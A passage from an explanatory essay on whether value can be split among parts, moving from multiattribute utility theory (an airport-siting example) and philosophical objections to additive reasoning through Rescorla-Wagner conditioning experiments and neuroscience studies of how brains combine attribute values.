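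Keeney and Sicherman admit that such questions are very hard, because they involve extreme levels and require the person to consider all the attributes at once. The consultants therefore checked the relative sizes of the constants with trade-offs between two attributes. Sicherman's program can make a similar check. In one demonstration, a site that costs 1,000 million pesos and has 800 casualties per accident is as good as one that costs 2,500 million and has 300 casualties. This equivalence implies constants only 3 percent smaller than those in the table.

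The constants also depend on the ranges. The 0.48 for cost is the value of going from 4,000 to 500 million pesos with everything else at its worst. If every site cost between 500 and 1,000 million, the constant would be much smaller, even for a director with identical preferences. The constants therefore don't measure how much the director cares about cost or access time in general.

An attribute's contribution also depends on the levels of the others. Raising capacity from worst to best adds 0.60 to utility when the other five attributes are at their worst, but only 0.156 (from 0.844 to 1) when they are at their best. Cost alone adds 0.48, and cost and capacity together add 0.827 rather than 1.08, so their interaction is −0.253.

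### Two sites and a plain weighted sum

Sicherman compares two invented sites. One has the best levels of cost, capacity and access time but the worst levels of safety, displacement and noise. The other is halfway between the best and worst levels on every attribute.

For the cheap site, the factors for cost, capacity and access time are

- 1 − 0.877 × 0.48 = 0.579
- 1 − 0.877 × 0.60 = 0.474
- 1 − 0.877 × 0.10 = 0.912

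The other three attributes have utility 0, so their factors are 1. The product is 0.250, so 1 − 0.877u = 0.250 and u = 0.855. Sicherman's program gives the halfway site a utility of 0.841, so the director should slightly prefer the cheap site.

A plain weighted sum reverses the order of the two sites. The program divides the constants by 1.89 so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.254 for cost, 0.317 for capacity and 0.053 for access time. The cheap site then scores 0.624 and the halfway site 0.679. The cheap site loses 0.376 in the plain sum for being dangerous, disruptive and noisy, but only 0.145 in the director's own utility function.

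Neither site was a real proposal, and the gap between them is only 0.014. Still, the example shows that a plain sum can rank the wrong option first even when its weights have exactly the right proportions.

### When some sum gives the right ranking

A different sum may work where this one fails if no gambles are involved, because the analyst then only needs numbers that put the options in the right order. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, calls such a score a value function and reserves "utility function" for scores that also handle uncertainty.

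The economist Gérard Debreu proved the central result in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960). Suppose at least three attributes matter and every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, a condition called *mutual preferential independence*. If preferences are also consistent and change without sudden jumps, they can be represented by a value function that is a sum of one function per attribute. Any two such sums for the same preferences differ only in their zero points and in a common unit. The preferences therefore determine what proportion of the difference between two options comes from each attribute.

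Keeney describes an application to school budgets. Roche, a doctoral student at Harvard, questioned nine administrators and school committee members about four junior-high programs, measuring each program by the percentage of students at or above grade level. Every pair of attributes was preferentially independent of the remaining attributes, so Roche could construct an additive value function. Keeney warns that this function isn't necessarily suitable for decisions under uncertainty.

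Two attributes need an extra condition. With only two, preferential independence means little more than that a better level of either one is always better. Take the score x + y + x²y, where x and y are zero or more. It rises with both attributes, but no sum can reproduce its ranking:

- The options (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1. In any sum, raising x from 0 to 1 must therefore be worth the same as raising y from 0 to 1.
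- The options (2, 1) and (1, 3) both score 7, so raising x from 1 to 2 must be worth the same as raising y from 1 to 3.
- It follows that raising x from 0 to 2 must be worth the same as raising y from 0 to 3. But (2, 0) scores 2 and (0, 3) scores 3.

The extra condition, called the Thomsen condition, is that the third tie must hold whenever the first two do. Duncan Luce and John Tukey used a similar condition in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), which derives additive scales for two attributes by algebra, without Debreu's assumption of smoothness.

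A third attribute makes the extra condition unnecessary because changes in the other two can be measured against it. If z is added to the score above, raising x from 1 to 2 is worth 1 unit of z when y is 0 and 4 units when y is 1. The trade-off between x and z depends on y, so the score fails the ordinary test of preferential independence.

### The same ranking on another scale

Since the airport preferences pass the test, some sum must rank the sites correctly. Its terms are the logarithms of the factors in the product, with the sign reversed. The cheap site gets 0.546 for cost, 0.747 for capacity and 0.092 for access time, for a total of 1.385. The halfway site gets 1.338. These totals again rank the sites correctly, with no interaction term.

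Whether a score is additive can thus depend on the scale. If an agent scores options by multiplying two positive parts, the sum of their logarithms ranks the options the same way. Suppose the parts are 2 and 8, and each has a baseline of 1. The product is 16, a gain of 15 over the baseline. The first part adds 1 on its own, the second adds 7, and the interaction adds the remaining 7. Shapley's rule splits the interaction evenly, so the first part gets 4.5 (30 percent) and the second gets 10.5 (70 percent). In base-2 logarithms, the same option scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the split is 25 and 75 percent, with no interaction. If the agent squared its scores instead, the split would be 38 and 62 percent.

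An observer who sees only how an agent ranks outcomes that are certain can't tell these scales apart. The observer might choose the additive scale because it has no interactions to divide, but would learn nothing about the agent by doing so.

Some interactions remain under every change of scale. The agent in the earlier example switches from preferring a pleased overseer to preferring servers once it has a task. Taking logarithms, squaring or any other change that preserves the order of the scores also preserves this reversal, so no sum can represent the agent's preferences.

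An observer should therefore ask whether an interaction ever changes the ranking of two options. If it never does, the interaction may come only from the scale.

### Why gambles fix the scale

For the airport director, the choice of scale matters as soon as the outcome is uncertain. Consider two gambles on a site where safety, noise, access time and displacement are all at their worst:

- an even chance of the best cost and best capacity together, or the worst of both;
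- an even chance of the best cost with the worst capacity, or the worst cost with the best capacity.

In both gambles, cost and capacity are each equally likely to be at their best or worst level. The gambles differ only in how those levels occur together. Under the director's utility function, the all-or-nothing gamble has an average utility of 0.5 × 0.827 = 0.414. The other has an average utility of 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.540, so the director prefers the gamble that guarantees one good attribute.

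Any additive score gives the two gambles the same average. The logarithmic scale gives 0.647 for both, so an adviser who averaged logarithms would wrongly conclude that the director didn't care which gamble to take.

Peter Fishburn, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), identified the condition under which utility can be written as a sum over attributes when outcomes are risky. The condition, now usually called *additive independence*, requires a person to be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken separately, the same probabilities. This is much stronger than preferential independence. The airport preferences satisfy preferential independence but not additive independence, so an additive score exists for sites with known outcomes but not for gambles on them.

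A critic that learns from prediction errors is like the director's utility function in that its scale matters. When the future is uncertain, the critic's forecast tends toward the average, so replacing its scores with their logarithms would change which gambles look best. Byrnes's claim that the valence guess is roughly a sum therefore applies to one particular scale. Interactions on that scale would be evidence against the claim even if they never changed the order of two certain outcomes.

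### Adding up overlapping groups

When additive independence fails for single attributes, it may still hold for groups. Fishburn showed in 1967 that if a person cares only about the probabilities within each of several groups of attributes, utility is a sum with one term per group, even if the groups overlap. This condition on preferences is called *generalized additive independence*.

It could fit the shared computer. Suppose that the value of easy logins depends on the response time for trivial requests, and that the value of fast computation does too, but that logins and computation don't otherwise interact. Then

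u = f(logins, trivial requests) + g(trivial requests, computation)

With ten levels for each attribute, a full table would contain 1,000 utilities, while the two smaller tables contain 100 each. The difference grows quickly with more attributes.

The main benefit for attribution is that an observer can credit a group without dividing the credit within it. In the agent's plan, the task and the servers together account for 8 points and the overseer for 1. The observer doesn't have to decide how to divide the 6 points that the task and the servers produce jointly.

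When groups overlap, though, even the group totals are partly arbitrary, because any amount that depends only on the response time for trivial requests can move from f to g without changing any utility. If the observer reports that "logins and trivial requests" contributed 0.5, part of that number may come from how the observer wrote the formula. The usual remedy is to fix a baseline and count the shared attribute's own contribution only once.

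### Organic wholes and the additive fallacy

Philosophers have raised a more general objection to dividing value among parts. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes for which the two differ *organic*. For example, he thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that mere consciousness also has little value, but that consciousness of a beautiful object is very valuable. He also thought that, although wickedness and pain are both bad, wickedness followed by punishment might be less bad on the whole than wickedness that goes unpunished.

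Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticizes a common method of argument in ethics, in which a philosopher compares two cases that differ in only one factor and draws a conclusion about the factor in general. James Rachels used this method in 1975 with an example in which Smith drowns a young cousin for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning by accident and simply watches. Smith and Jones seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

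Kagan replies that this assumes that a factor that matters in one case matters in every case. That would follow if the moral status of an act were a sum of separate contributions, but the factors might combine in some other way. In one of Kagan's examples, killing an attacker to save your own life seems no worse than letting the attacker die to save it. This doesn't show that killing an innocent stranger is no worse than letting one die, because self-defense may cancel a difference that exists in other cases.

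Cutting access time from 90 to 12 minutes adds 0.10 to the utility of an airport site that is otherwise as bad as possible, but only 0.014 to one that is otherwise perfect. An analyst who compared only two nearly perfect sites would be misled into thinking that access time hardly matters.

However, this is a problem with relying on one comparison, and it doesn't show that factors have no measurable effects. An analyst can repeat the comparison with the other factors at different levels, as in the independence tests. Kagan's objection is strongest against arguments that skip this step. The additive assumption is better understood as a premise to check.

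How much a single comparison can show depends on how the factors combine. If they multiply and are always positive, a factor that makes one case worse makes every case worse, though by different amounts. A single pair of cases then shows the direction of the effect, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a multiplier can be zero, as self-defense might be in Kagan's example, the comparison can show no effect even though the factor matters in other cases, and logarithms don't help because zero has no logarithm.

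The reply has limits in ethics. The director could consider a site with a different access time and everything else unchanged, because the attributes were numbers in a table. It is harder to change a killing into a letting die without also changing who caused the danger or what the person intended. Ethics also has no procedure like the director's gambles for measuring how much worse one act is than another, so it may be impossible to tell whether an apparent interaction depends on the scale.

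Repeated comparisons can measure an interaction, but they don't settle which part should get the credit for it. Moore thought that each part keeps the value it has by itself, and that the combination adds a further value that belongs to the whole and not to any part. Applied to the agent's plan, this gives 2 for the task, 0 for the servers, 1 for the overseer and 6 for the task and servers together. Moore's method is better than Shapley's for predicting what the agent will choose, because these four numbers are enough to reconstruct all eight of the agent's scores and Shapley's three are not.

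## Lights, tones and how animals divide credit

An experimenter can't ask a rat to weigh one attribute against another, as the airport consultants could ask the director, but can control what the rat learns about a light and a tone, present the two together with food, and then test each one alone. This is the oldest experimental form of the attribution problem. It also shows how each part got its share of the credit, which the director's answers could not.

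In *Pavlovian conditioning*, a neutral cue such as a tone signals an event that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock. The animal begins to respond to the cue in ways that suit the event, so a rat might wait at the food port or freeze. Experimenters use the size of the response to infer the cue's *associative strength*, V, which is how strongly the cue leads the animal to expect the event. For a cue that signals food, V is the closest measurable thing to the cue's valence, though the two can differ.

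### One prediction error for all the cues

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed that on each trial, every cue present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total)

Here λ is the strength the outcome can support, which is higher for a bigger reward and zero if nothing happens. V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the type of outcome. The simple critic that divided a reward of 4 between a finished task and a pleased overseer learned in the same way. Temporal-difference learning adds the value of the next state, which this rule lacks because it treats a whole trial as one moment.

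Earlier theories compared the outcome with each cue's own strength, so that animals learned about each cue separately. Rescorla and Wagner instead compared it with V_total, the summed strength of all the cues present. As Pearce and Bouton (2001) explain in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, this change allowed the Rescorla-Wagner model to account for far more experimental findings.

One of these is *blocking*, which Byrnes's "finders keepers" remark describes. Leon Kamin gave rats a shock after cue A until they had learned the connection, then gave them the same shock after A and a new cue B together. The rats learned very little about B.

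The rule gives this result if we set λ to 1 and the combined learning rate αβ to 0.25. The error shrinks by a quarter on each trial with A alone, so A's V reaches 0.94 after ten trials. When B is added, the remaining error is only 0.06. The two cues share it equally, and B ends up at 0.03. If neither cue had been trained before, both would end up at 0.5. If each cue's V were updated only from its own error, B would reach 0.94 after ten trials, as A did.

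B's strength of 0.03 correctly measures what the rat has learned about B, but it is a poor guide to how reliably B signals a shock. A shock followed B every time, but B gained almost no strength because the rat already expected the shock from A when B was introduced.

Kamin's own explanation of blocking, as Pearce and Hall (1980) describe it, is that an outcome has no effect on learning when a cue that already predicts it is present. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed instead that animals stop paying attention to cues that predict an outcome less well than the cues presented with them. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the animal will learn about B at full speed as soon as there is an error to learn from. If Mackintosh is right and the animal is ignoring B, it will learn slowly even then. Pearce and Bouton review evidence for both accounts and conclude that blocking probably has more than one cause.

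### Two good cues and one reward

The rule makes a stranger prediction about *overexpectation*. An experimenter first trains A and B separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together with the same single reward.

| Trial with both cues | V of A | V of B | Predicted | Received | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
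| 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| After many trials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each cue should lose half its strength, even though the same reward has followed it on every trial of the experiment. Animals do respond less to each cue alone after this training. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025), which uses this design with mice, gives Rescorla and Wagner's explanation that the animals add the two predictions and expect more reward than they get.

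Overexpectation is also evidence about whether a thought's valence is the sum or the average of its concepts' valences, which Byrnes left unclear. An animal that averaged two cues worth 1 each would expect a reward of 1, exactly what it received, and neither cue would lose value. The loss is therefore evidence against a pure average, at least for lights and tones. Any prediction above 1 would produce some loss, so the result doesn't show that the animals compute a full sum.

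The rule also allows negative strengths. Suppose food follows A alone but nothing follows A and B together. A settles at 1, so B must settle at −1 to bring the total down to zero. Nothing bad has ever happened after B, but B now lowers the predicted value of any plan or situation that contains it. Testing B alone would not show this, because an animal that expects no food from B responds the same way as one that has never met B. But adding B to a different cue that signals food reduces the response to that cue, and B gains strength slowly if food later follows it.

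### When no sum works

In *negative patterning*, food follows A alone and B alone, but not A and B together. Animals and people can learn this, but the rule as stated so far can't account for it. If the three types of trial are equally common, the strengths of A and B settle at one third each, so the rule predicts that the animal will respond twice as strongly to the combination as to either cue alone, even though the combination never brings food.

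A change of scale wouldn't help either, because adding A to nothing raises the response and adding A to B lowers it.

Wagner and Rescorla repaired their theory by assuming that a combination of cues creates an additional cue, which gains and loses strength like any other. A and B then have a strength of 1 each, and the additional cue has a strength of −2. It plays the same role as the 6TS term in the score of the agent's plan. The theory is still additive, but the sum now includes the additional cue.

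This repair is open to the objection a reader made to Byrnes, that one can keep adding concepts until a sum fits. But psychologists can test the theory by checking which problems the animals find difficult and how they respond to new combinations.

John Pearce's theory abandons the parts. An animal learns a single strength, E, for each whole pattern, and it responds to other patterns according to how similar they are. The similarity of two patterns is

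(number of shared cues)² / (number of cues in the first × number of cues in the second)

Patterns A and AB share one cue, so their similarity is 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5. A and B share no cues, so their similarity is 0. Negative patterning now has a solution without an additional cue. If E is 2 for A, 2 for B and −2 for AB, the response to A is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and likewise for B. The response to AB is −2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

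The two theories make the same prediction in the simplest experiment, in which an experimenter rewards A and B together. If A and B have separate strengths that add up, A alone has a strength of 0.5. Pearce's theory gives the pattern AB a strength of 1 and A alone half of that, which is also 0.5. If Pearce is right, the animal responds to A only because A resembles something that brought food, so an observer who naturally gave A half the credit would be wrong, because A has no share at all.

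Other designs separate the theories. The table shows what each theory predicts, assuming that the combination adds no cue of its own and that the animals learn nothing about the cage itself.

| Training, then test | Sum of separate cues | Pearce's whole patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB rewarded, test A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A rewarded, then AB rewarded, test B (blocking) | 0 | 0.25 |
| A and B rewarded separately, then AB rewarded, test A (overexpectation) | 0.5 | 1 |

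The loss of responding in overexpectation favors the sum, but an experiment by Redhead and Pearce supports Pearce's theory. Pigeons received food after A alone and after BC, but not after ABC, and they found ABC harder to distinguish from BC than from A. Pearce's formula predicts this because it makes ABC twice as similar to BC as to A (2/3 against 1/3). A sum predicts the opposite, because B and C together should produce a stronger response than A and so stand out more from the unrewarded ABC. Pearce and Bouton also report that when animals are tested on new combinations, some experiments favor sums and others whole patterns.

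Neither theory easily explains how one cue can change what another means. Ross and Holland gave rats food after a light followed by a tone, but not after the tone alone. Rats normally rear up at a light that signals food and jerk their heads at a tone that signals food. These rats seldom jerked their heads at the tone alone, but did so much more when the light came first. The light strengthened the rats' usual response to a tone, which suggests that it was not simply adding some strength of its own. Holland later found that such a light kept its effect even after he repeatedly presented it without food. The light mattered because of its effect on something else, as the servers did in the agent's plan.

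### Parts or wholes, depending on experience

The mixed evidence may mean that animals and people can treat a compound either way. *Stimulus coding in human associative learning* (Melchers, Shanks and Lachnit, 2008) reviews the evidence for this.

In one experiment, Williams and Braker asked people to work out which lamps made a machine run. Before the main task, one group solved a problem in which the effect of each combination followed from its parts, and another group solved a problem in which it didn't. Both groups then learned that the machine ran when lamps A and X were on but not when B and X were on. Asked about single lamps, the first group predicted that the machine would run with A more often than with B, while the second group guessed. Both groups had the same evidence about A and B and had mastered the task, but only the first had divided the credit between the lamps.

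The harder problem may have just confused the second group. Melchers and colleagues tested this by making the main task negative patterning, which requires treating the pair as a whole. People who had practiced on combinations now did better than people who had practiced on parts, so the practice had taught them something. Alvarado and Rudy had found a similar transfer in rats.

Several other factors shift the balance:

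- People rely more on parts if the instructions tell them that each cue either causes the outcome or doesn't. Melchers and colleagues found that the human conditioning studies that successfully produced blocking had used instructions of this kind, while the unsuccessful ones hadn't.
- People add up the size of a circle and the angle of a line, but they treat the brightness and saturation of a color as a single whole. Animals likewise tend to add up a tone and a light more than they do two visual cues.
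- In one study, blocking appeared when the cues were symbols on separate cards, but there was little sign of it when they were on the same card.

The second has exceptions, and Melchers and colleagues suggest that researchers need to know more about how animals perceive the cues.

Lachnit, Thorwart and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time*, ran four experiments on people, using skin responses, judgments about causes and fast classification. Measures of early processing of a compound fit Pearce's theory, while measures of later processing fit theories based on parts. The same person could therefore give a compound two different scores, depending on when the experimenter measured them.

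All this makes it risky to assume that an agent has a fixed way of combining its concepts. A score that is additive in one task may not be additive in another task or after different training.

### Looking for the sum in the brain

If the brain follows something like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, some neurons should signal the total prediction and others the error. Waelti (2001) recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys during blocking, with juice as the reward. When a trained cue and a new one appeared together, the neurons responded little or not at all to the juice, as expected if the trained cue had already predicted it.

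Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested whether an artificial dopamine signal could undo blocking. They trained rats for 14 or 15 sessions to expect sugar water during a 30-second sound. For four more days, they played the sound together with a flashing light and gave the same reward. The sound already predicted the sugar water, so the rats should have learned little about the light.

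In one group of rats, a gene made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and the experimenters activated those neurons with a laser for one second at each delivery of sugar water. A second group received the same laser pulses but lacked the gene. A third had the gene but received the pulses between trials. The next day, the experimenters presented the flashing light alone, with no reward. On the first trial, the first group spent more time at the reward port than either other group.

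The effect was modest. The study used 28 rats, and the difference between the groups across all three test trials fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The stimulation could also have made the sugar water better, which would have created a real prediction error. To rule this out, Steinberg and colleagues paired the stimulation with one of two equally attractive flavors, and the rats didn't come to prefer that flavor.

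It is less clear that the flashing light gained value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments that also activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning. The cues became associated with the events that followed them but acquired no value. On this view, the stimulated rats went to the port because the light made them think of sugar water, not because the light had become attractive. Their behavior on the test would look much the same either way.

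Overexpectation requires the brain to combine two predictions it has never combined before. Yuji Takahashi and colleagues (2009), in *The orbitofrontal cortex and ventral tegmental area are necessary for learning from unexpected outcomes*, studied two regions that might contribute to this. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes, and the ventral tegmental area is a small midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. Rats with an inactivated orbitofrontal cortex failed to learn from the difference between the reward they should have expected and the one they got. The rats still had this deficit when tested later, so the inactivation had impaired learning and not just performance.

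Inactivating the ventral tegmental area on both sides of the brain also disrupted the learning. So did inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex on one side and the ventral tegmental area on the other, which leaves each region with one working half but cuts most of the communication between them. This last result suggests that the dopamine neurons need the orbitofrontal cortex's prediction to compute the error.

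Takahashi, Chang and colleagues (2013) then recorded from single orbitofrontal neurons in rats (*Neural Estimates of Imagined Outcomes in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Drive Behavior and Learning*). The neurons' activity reflected estimates of outcomes the rats had never received, such as the larger reward that two trained cues together seem to predict. Briefly silencing the neurons at the right time abolished the learning.

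The orbitofrontal cortex doesn't seem necessary for learning from every kind of failed prediction. In *Different methods of fear reduction are supported by distinct cortical substrates* (2020), rats learned that a tone and a flashing light each signaled a shock. They needed the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to become less afraid through overexpectation, but not to become less afraid when the shocks stopped. A single cue's prediction is enough to produce an error when shocks stop, but in overexpectation there is an error only if the brain adds the two cues' predictions together.

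Rats may not show the sum in their behavior even when their brains compute it. In *Neural correlates of two different types of extinction learning*, rats responded to two trained cues together about as much as to a control compound during the first day of combined training. Their behavior that day gave no sign that they expected more from the combination, perhaps because they were already responding about as much as they could.

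The brain can respond to a cue even when the cue has low value. Lopatina, McDannald and colleagues (2015), in *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues*, recorded from rats learning about three new cues, which signaled more reward than before, less reward, or, for the blocked cue, no change. Some neurons came to respond specifically to the blocked cue. An observer could mistake these responses for evidence that the rat valued the cue, or could measure only the cue's value and wrongly conclude that the rat had learned nothing about it.

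A blocked cue's low value may also be temporary. If the cue that was trained first is removed and the reward keeps coming, the prediction error returns and the blocked cue immediately begins to gain strength. With a learning rate of 0.25, the light that had a strength of 0.03 after blocking would reach 0.27 after one rewarded trial on its own, and 0.69 after four.

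## Unfamiliar foods and the human frontal cortex

Rats in an overexpectation experiment have to work out what two familiar cues predict together. People do much the same when they judge a dish that combines two foods they know. Someone who has eaten jelly and drunk tea, but never tried tea-flavored jelly, can still say how much they would pay for it. Research on such judgments focuses mainly on the orbitofrontal cortex, which rats need for overexpectation, and the overlapping ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the frontal lobes near the midline.

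### Thirteen foods nobody had tasted

In 2013, neuroscientists from London and Oxford published an experiment with 13 invented foods, including tea jelly, tomato jam, beetroot custard and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Nineteen people looked at the foods without tasting or smelling them, then chose between pairs of them in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of local neural activity. They had agreed to eat one of their choices after the scan. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of the chosen food, which the researchers estimated from each person's bids in an auction after the scan.

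This shows that the region's activity follows value, but not how the brain works out that value. To find out, the researchers used *repetition suppression*, the tendency of neurons to respond less to something they have just responded to. If thinking of tea jelly uses some of the neurons that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after a person thinks of tea than just after they think of avocado.

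Each person learned which abstract shapes stood for which foods. In the scanner, a shape appeared for 0.8 seconds and the person imagined the taste, smell and texture of the food. Every food had two shapes, so the researchers could repeat a food without repeating a shape.

Early in the experiment, the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, did indeed respond less to tea jelly after tea than after an unrelated ingredient. The medial prefrontal cortex also responded less to tea after jelly than after avocado, although the person was now imagining only ordinary foods. The researchers propose that imagining tea jelly had activated the memories of tea and jelly at the same time and linked them. The link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more (a correlation of 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus, after allowing for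 the value of the ingredients).

The effects were clear in the first of three 20-minute sessions but much weaker in the other two, even though the medial prefrontal cortex went on tracking the value of the chosen foods. They were also weaker in a second group of 19 people who had eaten one sample of each new food beforehand. The brain may therefore build a new food's value from memories of its ingredients at first, and then rely on a stored representation of the whole. If so, dividing the value of tea jelly between tea and jelly could describe how the brain produces that value at the start of the experiment but not at the end.

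Even at the start, the experiment doesn't show that the brain adds two values. A person might combine the two memories into one imagined taste and then score that taste. Someone who likes both tomatoes and jam may be disgusted by the thought of tomato jam. This would produce a large negative interaction, but it would come from the world model's prediction and not from the critic, as in Byrnes's account of the lock and the candy.

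### Predicting bids from nutrients

A more direct test is to measure the parts and see whether a sum of them predicts the value of the whole. Suzuki, Cross and O'Doherty (2017), in *Elucidating the underlying components of food valuation in the human orbitofrontal cortex*, did this with 23 people and 56 familiar foods. In the scanner, each person had $3 per trial and bid $0, $1, $2 or $3 for a food, under auction rules that made it best to bid honestly. Each person bid on every food four times, and their average bid served as its value to them. They learned only after bidding that they would also judge how much fat, carbohydrate, sugar, protein, sodium and vitamins each food contained.

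The researchers then fitted a weighted sum to each person's bids. Six nutrients can be included or left out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and the best of the 64 models was

value = b₀ + b₁ × fat + b₂ × carbohydrate + b₃ × protein + b₄ × vitamins

The researchers tested a model by predicting the bid for each of the 56 foods from weights fitted to the other 55, then correlating predicted and actual bids. For the best model, the average correlation across the 23 people was about 2.6 standard deviations above zero (t = 12.36 with 22 degrees of freedom), so the model worked for nearly everyone. The t-statistic doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were. People's beliefs about nutrients predicted bids better than the actual nutrient content did, and calories did not predict bids.

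Sugar is missing from the best model, but people may still have cared about it. Those who judged a food to be high in carbohydrate usually judged it to be high in sugar too, so a model that includes one improves little when the other is added. As with the finished task and the pleased overseer, we can learn little from the data about how to divide the credit between two parts that nearly always occur together.

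All 64 models were also sums, so the study shows that some sums predict better than others but doesn't show that a sum predicts better than a formula with interactions. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear combinations of nutrients may matter.

Suzuki and colleagues also asked where the brain represents a food's nutrients and its overall value. They trained a program to tell from the pattern of activity in a region whether a person was looking at a high- or low-value food, and did the same for each nutrient. The program could identify value from both the lateral (outer) and medial (inner) parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, but the four nutrients only from the lateral part. While people were considering a food, activity in the medial area that represented value became more closely coupled with activity in the lateral areas that represented nutrients. The researchers concluded that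 the lateral part represents the attributes and the medial part combines them.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding both the component values and their sum in the same brain. Lim, O’Doherty and Rangel (2013), in *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC*, had reported a similar division when people judged T-shirt designs by their look and their meaning. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected the combined value, while two regions farther back in the brain computed the values of the separate attributes.

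However, a brain region can carry information about an attribute that contributes little or nothing to the value, as with the rat neurons that responded to a blocked cue. Sugar could be read from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex too, although it didn't improve the prediction of bids. All four nutrients could also be read from the primary visual cortex, which mainly processes basic features of images.

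### Objects whose parts mean nothing alone

Pelletier, Aridan and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Preferential Role for Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* that people can also value a combination directly, without valuing its parts. They call this *configural* evaluation, as opposed to *elemental* evaluation, which adds up the values of separate attributes. For example, someone may value chocolate with peanuts more than the chocolate and the peanuts separately.

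Their experiments used "fribbles", invented objects with a body and four appendages. In the elemental condition, each of two appendages had its own price, and the value of the object was the total. In the configural condition, only the pair of appendages determined the price. A simplified version shows why no sum works there:

| | Second appendage: round | Second appendage: pointed |
| --- | --- | --- |
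| **First appendage: long** | 10 | 40 |
| **First appendage: short** | 40 | 10 |

Each appendage has an average price of 25, so knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the object's value. The interaction is 10 − 40 − 40 + 10 = −60. As in negative patterning, no change of scale removes the interaction.

Two members of the group had already tried such a task with 24 patients and 24 healthy people. Twelve of the patients had damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes parts of both regions discussed here, and the other twelve had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. Everyone watched fribbles sell at auction until they could pick the more valuable of two with at least 92 percent accuracy, then chose between fribbles for a cash bonus.

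In the configural condition, the patients with ventromedial damage chose the more valuable object less often than either of the other groups. In the elemental condition, they did about as well as healthy people, even when they had to combine two prices. If the region only computed a sum, one would expect the reverse.

The ventromedial patients had a deficit in the configural task, but the study doesn't establish that they had none in the elemental one. For each condition, the researchers estimated how strongly the difference in value between two objects influenced a person's choice. In the configural condition, the patients' odds ratio was 0.58 times that of healthy people (95 percent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.84). For elemental choices that required two prices, it was 0.93 times (0.64 to 1.37). These intervals overlap, and a direct test of whether the damage affected the two conditions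 differently was not significant (p = 0.11). An exploratory comparison of trials matched for difficulty also found no difference between the groups.

Evidence from brain damage can show that people need a region for a task, which a scan can't, but it can't show what the region contributes. A patient might fail because the damaged region normally computes the value, or because it retrieves a memory that another region uses to compute it. Damage also rarely stops at the edge of a region, and it can cut fibers that connect other parts of the brain.

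The 2021 study scanned 42 healthy people, a sample size based on a pilot study. People learned prices for both kinds of fribble and then bid on them. Pelletier and colleagues had publicly registered their prediction that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex would follow value more strongly for configurations, starting when the object appeared. Instead, the signal emerged a few seconds later, when people were entering their bids, and only for configurations. While the object was on the screen, the perirhinal cortex, a region involved in recognizing complex objects, also followed value more closely for configurations than for sums, although the effect of value was not significant in either condition alone.

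People also looked back and forth between the two appendages more often when the pair determined the price, and looked longer at each one when they had to add two prices. This held in the scanner and in a separate group of 33 people tested outside it, with usable eye recordings from most of them.

The missing signal for sums is hard to reconcile with the food and T-shirt studies, which found that the same region or a neighboring one reflected a combined value. Pelletier and colleagues suggest that people value familiar goods partly as configurations, so earlier studies may have measured configural value unintentionally. The nutrient study can't rule this out, since it compared only sums. But the elemental fribble task was also an unusual kind of valuation, because the instructions told people to add two prices. Doing arithmetic may not involve the regions people use to decide how much they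 like a snack. The researchers also analyzed the region's average activity, while others have found combined values only in the detailed pattern of activity.

### Changing the brain during a new choice

Researchers can use scans to see what brain activity accompanies a choice, and study people with brain damage to learn what they can no longer do. By disrupting a region temporarily, they can also compare the same animal with and without that region working. *Activation and disruption of a neural mechanism for novel choice in monkeys* (Bongioanni, Folloni and colleagues, 2021) combined scanning with focused ultrasound, which can alter activity in a small area deep in the brain without surgery.

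The monkeys chose between clusters of colored dots. Bongioanni explains that the color showed the amount of juice and the number of dots showed the probability of getting it. Some combinations were highly familiar and others were new. A monkey could remember the value of a familiar combination, but had to work out the value of a new one from its two attributes. The monkeys did this without special training.

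The medial frontal cortex was involved in these new choices. Disrupting it with ultrasound changed how the monkeys estimated the values of new options, while ultrasound aimed at nearby tissue did not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters directly changed the region's activity. But it doesn't identify what the region calculates, because disrupting an area that reads the two attributes, combines them or compares the results could alter the choices in similar ways.

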